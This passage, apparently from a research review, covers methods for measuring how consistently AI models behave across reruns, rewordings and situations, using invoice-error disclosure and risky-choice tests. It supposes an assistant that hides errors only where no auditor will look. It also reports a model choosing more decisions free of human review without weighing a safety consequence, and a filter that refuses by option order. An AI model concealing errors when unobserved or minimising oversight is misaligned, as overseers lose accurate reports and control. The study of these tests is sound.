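| Rate in the worst setting | 0.80 | 0 |
| Repeat consistency, (2p − 1)² | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| At least one disclosure in five runs of one random setting | over 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Five disclosures in five runs of one random setting | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Disclosure in all ten settings, one run each | 0.11 | 0 |

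B scores far higher than A on repeat consistency but lower on the worst setting. The last two rows also rank the models in opposite orders. If a tester picks one setting and runs it five times, the chance of a perfect record is four in five for B and one in three for A. If the tester instead runs each of the ten settings once, B will never have a perfect record.

One run per setting is still not enough to distinguish the models with confidence, because B will always produce exactly eight disclosures and A will do so 30% of the time. They can be separated with only two more runs, by repeating the two settings in which the model stayed silent. B will be silent in both again, while A will be silent in both only 4% of the time.

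Li and colleagues report results for a real pair of models like this. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts, almost the same as Kimi-K3, but it completed 46.9% of the tasks all 20 times, compared with 17.6% for Kimi-K3. Astra is closer to Model B, with many tasks that it nearly always completes and many that it nearly always fails. Neither model is a pure example of its type. If Kimi-K3 had a 57% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row.

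Rabanser and colleagues argue that a model like B is easier to manage. If it always fails on the same tasks, its operators can find those tasks and add safeguards, whereas a model like A might fail anywhere. This seems right for skills, but for conduct it depends on what the two settings where B stays silent have in common. If B stays silent only about payroll errors, the company can send payroll reports to a person. If B stays silent only when no auditor will read the report, its perfect repeat consistency means it reliably leaves errors uncorrected where nobody is likely to notice.

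### Splitting the variance

The difference between A and B can be stated exactly with the law of total variance. Pick a setting at random and run the model once. Both models disclose with probability 0.8, so the variance of the outcome is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each. The law splits this total into two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) within settings + variance of p between settings

Model A has the same rate in every setting, so its within-setting variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and its between-setting variance is 0. Model B's outcome never varies within a setting, so its within-setting variance is 0. Its rate is 1 in eight settings and 0 in two, which makes its between-setting variance 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

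The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between settings. It is 0 for A and 1 for B. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found values from 0.30 to 0.77 for different models on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Li and colleagues' published standard errors imply that roughly 85% of the variance in GPT-6 Astra's results lay between tasks, compared with a little under half for Kimi-K3.

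*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also uses the intraclass correlation for single runs (ICC) to show how repeated runs improve a measurement. The average of n runs has a reliability of n·ICC/(1 + (n − 1)·ICC). With an ICC of 0.3, averaging five runs raises the reliability from 0.30 to 0.68.

"Reliability" here describes the measurement, not how well the model behaves. In a capability test, some tasks are harder than others and a good test should separate them, so variance between tasks is useful. In a consistency test, the settings are supposed to pose the same choice, so variance between settings is the inconsistency the tester is looking for. Model B's intraclass correlation of 1 means that the test very reliably separates the settings where B discloses from those where it doesn't, not that B treats the settings alike.

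### More settings or more runs

The split also shows how a tester should spend a limited budget. Suppose the tester wants to estimate the average disclosure rate over a wide range of settings, picks M of them at random and runs each N times. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the estimated average:

variance of the average = between/M + within/(M × N)

Adding runs per setting reduces only the second term, while adding settings reduces both. With ten settings and five runs each, the standard error (the typical size of the mistake in the estimate) is 0.06 for Model A and 0.13 for Model B. Raising the number of runs per setting to 100 cuts A's standard error to about 0.01 but leaves B's at 0.13, because the tester has still seen only ten settings. If the tester instead spreads the original 50 runs across 50 settings, with one run each, the standard error is 0.06 for both models.

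A common mistake is to treat every run as a new setting. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025 instead of the correct 0.073.

Real tests vary more than one thing at a time, and generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements such as exam marks, extends the split to several sources at once. A tester of the assistant might vary the scenario, the wording of the prompt and the run. The theory then describes each result as an overall average plus separate contributions:

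result = average + scenario + wording + (scenario × wording) + run

The scenario term measures how much disclosure rates differ between scenarios, and the wording term measures how much they differ between phrasings. The combined term covers phrasings that matter only in some scenarios, such as a formal tone that would reduce disclosure at the hospital but not on the building site. The remaining variation is between identical runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly splits variation by question, rewording and run to study how rewording a prompt affects whether models answer correctly.

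The tester first runs a pilot study to estimate the variance of each term, then projects the precision of possible designs. Each variance is divided by the number of times the design samples that source:

variance of the average = scenario/S + wording/W + (scenario × wording)/(S × W) + run/(S × W × R)

S, W and R are the numbers of scenarios, wordings and runs. Suppose a pilot puts the four variances at 0.05, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08, so that half of the total is run-to-run variation. With four scenarios, two wordings and five runs, the standard error is 0.148. Doubling the runs takes another 40 calls to the model and lowers the standard error only to 0.145. Using those 40 calls for four more scenarios instead lowers it to 0.116. Adding runs helps less because the design already averages run-to-run variation over 40 calls.

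*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated data in which language models grade short texts by language learners. The coefficient for agreement among five runs of one model with one prompt was about 0.93 out of 1. The coefficient for how well one grade would carry over to other acceptable prompts and models was lower, at 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore invented the variances, so these figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about any real model.

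Real data show the same pattern. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI models grade chatbot responses from a safety benchmark as safe or unsafe. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings and running each combination eight times cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

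Many published margins of error account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks. Messing reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. The published margins, which count only reruns, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing included the differences between tasks and between the software setups around the models, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

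The preference for settings over runs assumes that the settings are a fair sample of the ones that matter, and that the tester wants estimates for settings outside the test. A tester would learn little about hospitals from a hundred near-copies of the building project. A company that will use the assistant for just ten kinds of report, and has tested all ten, can spend its whole budget on runs. Even when both assumptions hold, one run per setting gives the best estimate of the average, but the tester can't separate the variance within settings from the variance between them. Two or three runs in at least some of the settings are enough to start separating them.

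### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues used their measures to test whether better models are also more consistent. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They left out the other 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Besides the five repeated runs, they ran the tasks with paraphrased instructions, tool failures and altered data formats.

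The overall reliability score is the average of three parts: consistency across runs, robustness to such changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over two years, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Recent models were much better at estimating how often they would succeed, but their consistency across runs stayed low. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order.

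Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to tackle a task, so their runs vary more. Another possible explanation is that the formula counts consistent failure as consistency, so on hard tasks a model can lose points by improving. A weak model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time scores (2 × 0.1 − 1)² = 0.64, while a better model that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0. The better model would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to score higher than the weak one.

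Part of the gap between accuracy and repeat consistency may come from models passing through this middle range, which complicates the headline finding but doesn't overturn it. This effect can't explain why some recent models still did worse on paraphrased instructions, because that score is relative to each model's accuracy on the original instructions. The researchers also set the sampling randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so models may be less consistent in ordinary use than these scores suggest.

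The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and it measures whether agents succeed rather than which behaviour they choose. It acknowledges that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but notes that current agents are far from perfect. Even perfect ability wouldn't guarantee consistent propensities, since an assistant that can always find and describe its errors may still disclose them only in some settings.

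### Fitting a tendency to the choices

The scores so far count any change of choice between settings as variation, but a steady tendency can also produce different choices when the incentives differ. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model with a mild preference for red that must choose the pot with more money. The model wrongly chooses the red pot when it holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, but correctly chooses the blue pot when the amounts are $100 and $200. A flip rate would count this as a flip, although the same tendency explains both answers.

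The first question has a narrow band, because even a slight preference for red leads to failure, and the second has a wide one. When a band is narrow, the product of the formula's two S-curves never gets near 1, even for a model in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore make the sides of narrow bands steeper and rescale the curve, so that the chance of success is 1 in the middle and close to one half at the edges.

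The tester estimates a model's tendency, θ, from each question's band and a record of which questions the model got right. The estimate is the value of θ that makes this record most probable. Unlike an average score, it should stay roughly the same if the tester replaces the questions with easier or harder ones.

The researchers checked the method by using instructions to shift the tendencies of 12 models. They wrote seven instructions for each of four propensities, ranging from an extreme bias in one direction (−3) to an extreme bias in the other (+3). In most cases, the measured θ correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or more. Exceptions included one model whose measured introversion hardly changed. With no instruction, most models were near the middle of the scale, but Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk, close to the reckless extreme.

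They tested their prediction program, described earlier, on two sets of questions. The first had 360 questions about short passages, and for half of them the passage did not contain the answer. The relevant propensity was ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to make claims about things one doesn't know. Using only ratings of the abilities each question required, the program scored between 0.67 and 0.69 on average, where guessing would score 0.5. Adding the band for this propensity raised the averages to between 0.69 and 0.70.

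The second set came from six existing benchmarks, none of which was designed to measure propensities. The program trained on five and predicted results on the sixth. The bands improved its predictions for 10 of the 12 models, and the average gain was 0.019.

The gain is encouraging but small. The program worked from ratings of the questions, without the model's estimated θ, so the result supports the ratings more directly than it supports the claim that a tendency measured on one set of tasks carries over to another.

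In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released a battery of 8,376 questions for such measurements on a larger scale. Each question states a goal and offers three actions: one that serves the goal, one that a biased model would prefer, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. Each question is meant to separate two neighbouring levels of bias, such as +1 and +2, so it tests only one edge of the band. The tester needs questions from both sides of the band to locate a model within it.

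A tester could measure setting consistency directly by estimating θ separately in each of a propensity's ten contexts, such as financial advice or cybersecurity, and comparing the results. This would be difficult for some propensities, such as conformity, which has only 48 questions, or about five per context. The questions also vary in quality. Among the propensities with 420 questions each, the two AI models that produced and checked the bands agreed exactly on 62% of the questions about cooperativeness and 6% of those about psychopathy. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system.

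### Scoring errors

Every formula in this section assumes that each run has been correctly coded as one or zero. Suppose that in 100 runs the assistant discloses 60 times, stays silent 20 times and refuses to write the report 20 times. If the tester drops the refusals, the disclosure rate is 75%. If the tester counts them as non-disclosure, it is 60%. Neither method is wrong in itself, but the choice can alter a comparison between settings, because refusals tend to cluster in particular settings. If refusals are dropped, a setting in which the assistant nearly always refuses might disappear from the results. It is safer to report refusals as a third outcome, with a separate rate for each setting.

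Answers that the software cuts off can distort the results even more. In a multiple-choice test, Messing tried a prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran past the length limit. Messing excluded that prompt, and differences in prompts then accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. If Messing had scored the unfinished answers as wrong, the figure would have been 70%, and the models would have seemed extremely sensitive to wording.

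When the model's choice has to be found in a long report, testers often use another AI model to decide whether the report discloses the error. Random mistakes by this grader make the tested model look less consistent than it is. Suppose the grader misses 10% of real disclosures and wrongly finds a disclosure in 5% of the reports that don't contain one. Model B's measured disclosure rates become 0.9 and 0.05, and its repeat consistency drops from 1.00 to 0.67, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

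Systematic mistakes are harder to spot. If a grader looks for the word "correction", and hospital reports usually say "restated", the hospital will seem to have a low disclosure rate. In Messing's safety test, differences between the three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%. Using several graders reduces these effects but doesn't remove a bias that they share. Kishore built such a bias into simulated data by making all the AI graders favour longer texts. Every measure of reliability and agreement looked good, and the bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human grades with text length. In the invoice example, people would therefore need to check a sample of reports from every setting, including some that the grader marked as silent.

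A model can also get a perfect score when its answers don't depend on the content of the options. Suppose the tester always lists disclosure as the first of two options, A and B, and the model always picks A. Its disclosure rate is 100%, its flip rate is 0 and its repeat consistency is 1. If the tester swaps the options in half of the cases, the disclosure rate falls to 50% and every swapped pair flips. Repeat consistency is still 1, because the model gives the same answer each time a prompt is repeated.

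## Changing the wording, the order and the answer format

In a wording experiment, testers keep the decision fixed, change how the prompt presents it, and see whether the model's choice changes. This can reveal, for example, that a model always picks the first of two options, which would look consistent if the testers never swapped them.

### Building the experiment

Testers write a base prompt and a set of variants that each change one thing about it, which lets testers trace a shift in the model's choice to its cause. One variant might paraphrase the question, another might reverse the order of the options, and a third might ask for a free answer instead of a letter.

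Testers also need to run each version repeatedly to establish a baseline. If a model recommends disclosing the overlooked invoice in 70% of runs, two batches of 50 runs of the same prompt can easily differ by 9 percentage points, so a rate of 62% on a paraphrase is very little evidence that the wording changed the model's behaviour.

Someone also has to check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to paraphrase survey questions. They read 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and removed three that subtly changed the question.

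### Opinions and moral verdicts

Moore and colleagues' full set had 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in four languages. The larger models of the time were about as consistent as human participants, both across paraphrases and across related questions on one topic. They were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones such as euthanasia, and generally a little less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice. Earlier studies, mostly of smaller models, had found much less consistency.

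A year later, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) came to a more pessimistic conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested whether surveys can measure a model's "cultural alignment", or how closely its answers match the common views of a culture. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys, such as how important religion is in one's life, each with four graded answers. Five leading models answered each question with the answers listed in one order, for example from "very important" to "not at all important", and again with the order reversed. In another comparison, the models replied with either the number of an answer or its full text. The researchers set the sampling randomness to zero and averaged three runs.

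On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the same survey data. That standard deviation is fairly small, because national averages lie much closer together than individual people's answers, and a single step on a four-point scale is 0.33. Still, both changes are neutral details, so they shouldn't move the answers at all.

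Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote applicants' cover letters as 600 pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Each of six cultural dimensions had 100 pairs. The models rated the letters while the researchers varied the rating scale, the role in the prompt, whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone, and whether it had to give reasons first. Switching between scales of four, five and six points had effects of at most 0.09. The largest effect, 0.77, came from asking for reasons when the letters differed in long-term and short-term orientation.

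Not all of these changes are superficial. A model that writes out its reasons may reach a different conclusion. Of the three role prompts, only the one for the hiring manager mentions an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to prefer some letters over others.

The study's best-known result is about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had forced the model to choose between two outcomes and reported that it valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would rather save, for every pairing of 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale.

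GPT-4o was not being inconsistent when it answered the two scales differently, because adding a neutral answer changes the options. A forced-choice ranking that disappears once the model can call two lives equal is poor evidence that it would favour one nationality in practice. But the ranking may still reflect a slight leaning, like that of a person who calls two candidates equally good but always picks the same one when forced to choose. "No preference" may also be a stock reply that the model learned to give to sensitive questions.

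Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in what models say about a moral problem. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman dying with dementia asks every morning for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario they wrote three questions in the spirit of each of three theories: deontology, utilitarianism (which aims at the greatest total well-being) and virtue ethics (which looks at the character of the person acting). They gave the 36 prompts to three small open models. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a notation with symbols for what is necessary, possible or obligatory. The researchers then compared each set of three answers in pairs.

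The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, the rate for the dementia scenario with deontological questions, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across all scenarios, theories and models, the paper's tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%, and two thirds of the sets contained no conflict.

Even the 18% is hard to interpret, because the three questions in a set are not paraphrases. One asks whether it is morally correct to tell the lie, given that it violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another asks whether it is morally correct to tell the truth, given that this would put a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The standard for a conflict is also loose. In the paper's example, one answer makes the verdict depend on motives and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against harm and on long-term consequences. The researchers count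 this as a conflict because the two statements differ in meaning, though a person could easily hold both. They report no baseline from repeated runs, so some of the conflicts might have appeared without any change of wording.

### Questions with a right answer

In a capability test, researchers can use the answer key to tell whether a new wording made the model's answers worse or only different. *Brittlebench* alters questions from established benchmarks in subjects such as science and mathematics by paraphrasing them or by adding typos, stray spaces and quotation marks, or extra context. An AI judge and human experts checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the cases kept everything needed to answer.

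Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 percentage points of accuracy under the most harmful change to spelling or spacing, but only 0.4 points under the most harmful kind of paraphrase. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points. Among six open models, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Some pairs of changes cut the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by about 45% on one benchmark, far more than any single change did. An experiment that varies one detail at a time can therefore understate the effect of a messy real prompt.

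The altered prompts accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because the researchers ran each prompt only once and so could not separate the effect of the wording from ordinary run-to-run variation.

Two of their cautions also apply to tests of values. First, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language. Moore and colleagues also used paraphrases written by an AI model, so people's own rewordings might have caused more trouble in both studies. Second, typos had a large effect, and a model that changes its choice after a typo may have misread the options.

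### A sure payment or a gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues applied a much larger set of rewordings to a choice between a sure payment and a gamble. In the base prompt, the model is playing a game for tokens. It can take a fixed number of tokens or a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average. The sure payment ranges from 5 to 15 tokens, and the researchers posed each of these 11 choices 50 times.

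They calculated the model's certainty equivalent from its answers. This is the sure payment at which the model is equally likely to take the payment or the gamble. Suppose a gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, and a model accepts a sure 7 tokens instead in 10 of 50 runs, 8 tokens in 25 runs and 9 tokens in 40 runs. Its certainty equivalent is 8 tokens, because it accepts that payment half the time. It gives up 2 tokens on average to avoid the risk, which economists call risk aversion. A risk-neutral player cares only about the average, and a risk-seeking one would turn down a sure payment of more than 10 tokens.

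Asking about many payments makes the test more sensitive. If the researchers had offered only 5 tokens, nearly every model would have gambled under every wording, and the researchers would have learned little about the effect of rewording. The certainty equivalent also shows, in tokens, how much a rewording changes the model's choices.

The researchers changed the way of asking in four respects:

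- The model answered with a letter, in free text or in a structured data format.
- The prompt listed either the sure payment or the gamble first.
- The 11 choices came together in one conversation or each in its own.
- The model explained its thinking first or answered straight away.

They also rewrote the prompt. The 37 structural variants keep its meaning but change its form. Some use "5 in 10 times" instead of 50% or put the options in a table, and others use the tone of a legal document, a children's game or a detective novel. One of the 31 semantic variants is the original prompt, and the rest add something to it, such as the remark "It is a Tuesday" or the claim that most people choose the uncertain option.

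Some of these additions change more than surface details. In one semantic variant the tokens are hypothetical, and in another they convert into computing credits for the model, which changes what the model is playing for. Two of the structural variants give the model the goal of maximising its tokens, which comes close to telling it how to choose.

To see how behaviour has changed over time, the researchers tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, using only the four changes in the way of asking. Newer generations were more consistent, both when the researchers repeated the same prompt and when they changed the way of asking, with a few exceptions among the smaller versions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones of the same generation. The full-size models also became less averse to risk, as their certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1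 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

The last figure is as close to risk neutrality as this test can measure. GPT-5.6 gambles when the sure payment is 9 tokens and takes the payment when it is 10, where the two options have the same expected value. The estimate is halfway between those two payments.

Four current models went through every rewording except the change in reasoning, because some of them don't let users switch reasoning off. The table shows how much each model's certainty equivalents varied, in tokens. A larger number means a less stable model.

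| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identical prompt) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choices together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

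The first row gives a standard deviation, and the others give the largest gap between any two versions. For the structural and semantic variants, the gap covers only the steadiest 80%, which leaves out the worst rewordings.

In Mikaelson and colleagues' own figures, Opus 5 varied the most in every row, although they write at one point that it is "substantially more stable" than the other three. Variation between repeated runs cannot explain this. Reversing the order of the options moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by nearly a whole token, while a standard deviation of 0.312 with 50 runs per payment corresponds to an error of only about 0.04 tokens.

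The zeros for the other models are impressive but slightly overstate their consistency. The payments go up in steps of one token, so the test cannot detect a shift in a model's switching point from 9.2 to 9.8 tokens after a rewording, because the model would still switch between 9 and 10.

### Other beneficiaries, stakes and stories

The same study also made changes that could reasonably alter the choice. In one experiment, nine models played for themselves, on behalf of a person, or on behalf of another AI model. Five of them treated the beneficiaries differently, and all five were most cautious when playing for a person. These are the certainty equivalents of three of the nine:

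| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The prompt told the models to estimate what the beneficiary would prefer. Most people dislike risk, so the extra caution of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is sensible. GPT-5.6 Sol's identical scores suggest that it didn't consider the beneficiary's likely preferences.

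GPT-5.6 Sol's choices did change with the size of the stakes. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the tokens with dollars and raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million. Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it was willing to give up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the risk. It would have accepted roughly $9.2 million for certain instead of a gamble that paid either $5 million or $15 million. The share that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up rose from about 5% to about 15%. An investor who tested one of these models with a small sum would get a misleading idea of how it would handle a large one.

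The researchers then put the gamble into 13 short stories. In one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fund with a steady return and one that will return either 12% or 2% a year. In another, an AI system chooses between two sets of rules for how many decisions it may take without human review. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the stories, and most of all in the one about its own autonomy. In one run of that story, it had to choose between a guaranteed 14 unreviewed decisions in every 100 and an even chance of 80 or 10. It chose the 14 and explained that human oversight was not something it should try to minimise. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed close to risk neutrality in nearly all the stories, but they too were cautious with the pension fund.

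A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when the prompt described the sure option first. The refusals came from a safety filter and included no explanation, so the filter, rather than the model, may be sensitive to order. In either case, an irrelevant detail strongly affects whether a user gets an answer.

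### Steadiness from calculation

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more consistent because they increasingly maximise expected value, which means choosing the option with the highest average payoff. This calculation gives the same result whether the choice is presented in legal language or as a children's game, so a model that uses it will answer consistently even if it has no settled attitude to risk.

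Some of the evidence comes from the older OpenAI models, which were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the choices together or explained their thinking first. Both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare payoffs.

The researchers also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. Two AI judges read the models' explanations, including more than 13,000 in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases, and it was rarely wrong. The older models could do the arithmetic, but they more often chose based on the story instead. Among replies that followed the expected value, newer models were more likely to ignore the story altogether, with the share rising from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This is suggestive evidence at best, because a model's written explanation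 may not reflect what caused its choice.

Another result complicates the theory. In some stories, a low outcome had a stated and irreversible consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models were cautious in these stories, so they were not maximising expected value, yet rewording moved their choices by only 1% to 6% of the range between the best and worst outcomes. The shifts were 15% to 24% in cautious cases where the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue. The researchers conclude that a model may be steady whenever one clear rule fits the situation, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value. There were only three cases of each kind, but this broader explanation fits the evidence better. It is also consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's caution with millions of dollars. The prompt in that experiment stated the gamble's expected value,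 so Sol's caution was not due to a failure to calculate it.

A model that decides only by comparing numbers may overlook facts that should affect its decision. Mikaelson and colleagues describe several leading models as strikingly insensitive to the legal and moral constraints in the stories. In the autonomy story, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble offered an average of 45 unreviewed decisions, compared with 34 for the certain option, and chose the gamble. Its explanation did not mention that the bad outcome involved errors serious enough to trigger a safety review, a detail that is relevant under most norms. Comparing expected values also means counting every unit as equally valuable, but a retired teacher would be hurt more by a pension shortfall than helped by a surplus of the same size.

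Opus 5 responded to such facts, which accounts for some of its variation between stories. They don't justify the change of nearly a token when the options were reversed. A model can respond to a story without being sensitive to order. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were cautious with the teachers' pensions, yet reversing the options in the token game did not measurably change either model's choices.

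### When a choice survives rewording

If a model makes the same choice across dozens of tones, layouts and option orders, the tester can be confident that the result isn't an artefact of one prompt. This variation matters because a published finding about a model's values may rest on a single phrasing, and the ranking of nationalities shows how much a result can depend on the answer format.

Rewording cannot show why a model's choice stays the same, because a calculation, a stock reply and a settled preference would all produce the same answers. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, so their results may not carry over to a small chance of disaster, which is often what matters most for safety. They warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent.

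The assistant with the overlooked invoice might say that it would correct the earlier figure, however the question is worded. But the tester raises the subject in every version of the question, whereas an assistant filling in the report's final tables has to bring up the error without being asked.

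## Changing the task and situation around the choice

A company might use the same assistant to write a budget report and a newsletter. If the assistant corrects an earlier figure in the report but repeats it in the newsletter, its conduct depends on the task as well as on the decision. Psychologists had a similar argument about people for much of the twentieth century, over whether conduct comes from a person's character or from the situation. Their dispute produced two ideas of consistency and a method for telling a stable pattern from noise.

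### Character or situation

In 1929, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. Daily records covered behaviour such as how much of the time each boy talked at the table and how much he played alone. If some boys were more outgoing than others, a boy who stood out in one situation should have stood out in the rest. But the average correlation across situations was only about 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mischel recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004) that the shock eventually led Newcomb to switch to social psychology.

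Later researchers kept finding low correlations. In 1968, Mischel reviewed the evidence in *Personality and Assessment* and argued that psychologists were wrong to look for personality in consistency across situations. They had assumed that a conscientious person would be more conscientious than other people in almost any situation, and the data did not support this. Many colleagues took the book as an attack on the idea of personality itself.

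High values of these correlations require less consistency than making the same choice in every situation. Everyone may talk less in a library than at dinner, yet the correlation can be perfect if the most talkative person at dinner is also the most talkative in the library, and so on down the order. People often lack even this weaker kind of consistency.

The most widely accepted reply was to average behaviour over many occasions. Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that a single occasion is a poor sample of someone's behaviour, and that stable differences between people appear once researchers combine many occasions. Using the formula given earlier for the reliability of an average, a correlation of 0.14 between single situations gives an average over 21 situations a reliability of 21 × 0.14/(1 + 20 × 0.14), or about 0.77. By this calculation, Newcomb's boys did differ in how outgoing they were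 overall, although a boy's behaviour in one situation did little to predict his behaviour in another.

A recent study of computer games fits Epstein's view. *Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,830 people who had each played at least 50 competitive matches in both of two games. League of Legends rewards players who specialise in a few characters, while Teamfight Tactics rewards those who adapt their strategy during a match. The players were still consistent across the two games in how much variety they chose.

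A person's average behaviour is less useful for predicting what they will do on a particular occasion. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare such averages to climate. San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles on average, but a meteorologist who studied only those averages would never learn to forecast the weather. Mischel and Shoda suspected that some of the variation researchers were averaging away was itself a stable feature of the person.

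### If this situation, then this behaviour

To test this, Shoda, Mischel and a colleague studied another summer camp, this time for children aged 7 to 13. They defined situations by what they meant to the children, whereas previous studies had usually defined them by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. The researchers asked children and staff to describe individual campers, and noted the conditions attached to these descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two most prominent features were whether an encounter was friendly or hostile and whether the other person was a child or an adult.

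The researchers chose five situations: another child teases or provokes the camper, another child approaches them in a friendly way, an adult praises them, an adult warns them, and an adult puts them in time-out. Observers then watched each camper for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

The researchers compared each child with the other children in the same situation. This controlled for the fact that nearly all children are more aggressive when teased than when praised. The result was a profile of the situations in which a particular child was unusually aggressive or calm. The researchers calculated this profile twice, from two separate sets of encounters. If the variation in a child's profile were only noise, the average correlation between the two profiles would be zero.

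Mischel and Shoda report average correlations of 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer approached in a friendly way. A second child was most aggressive in response to friendly approaches. Psychologists call such profiles "if-then" patterns.

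The correlations are well above zero but modest, and the one for friendly talk is weak. The camp was a treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, as Mischel notes, so the patterns may have been more pronounced than in other children. A study of 63 college students gave some support in a more ordinary setting. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than other students, but their if-then profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5.

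Setting consistency means doing the same thing in every situation, as an assistant does if it always discloses its errors. An assistant that always discloses its errors to auditors and never to anyone else is consistent in a different sense, because its behaviour varies in the same way each time. Anyone who knows the pattern can predict exactly what it will do, but it has no setting consistency.

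### The claim that models have coherent utilities

Mazeika and colleagues, whose ranking of human lives by nationality came up earlier, make the most ambitious claim of stability among researchers who study AI models. They described about 500 outcomes in words, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a life, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then looked for one number per outcome that would together reproduce the choices. Economists call such numbers utilities.

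Because a model doesn't always choose the same way, they used a formula that allows for noise:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

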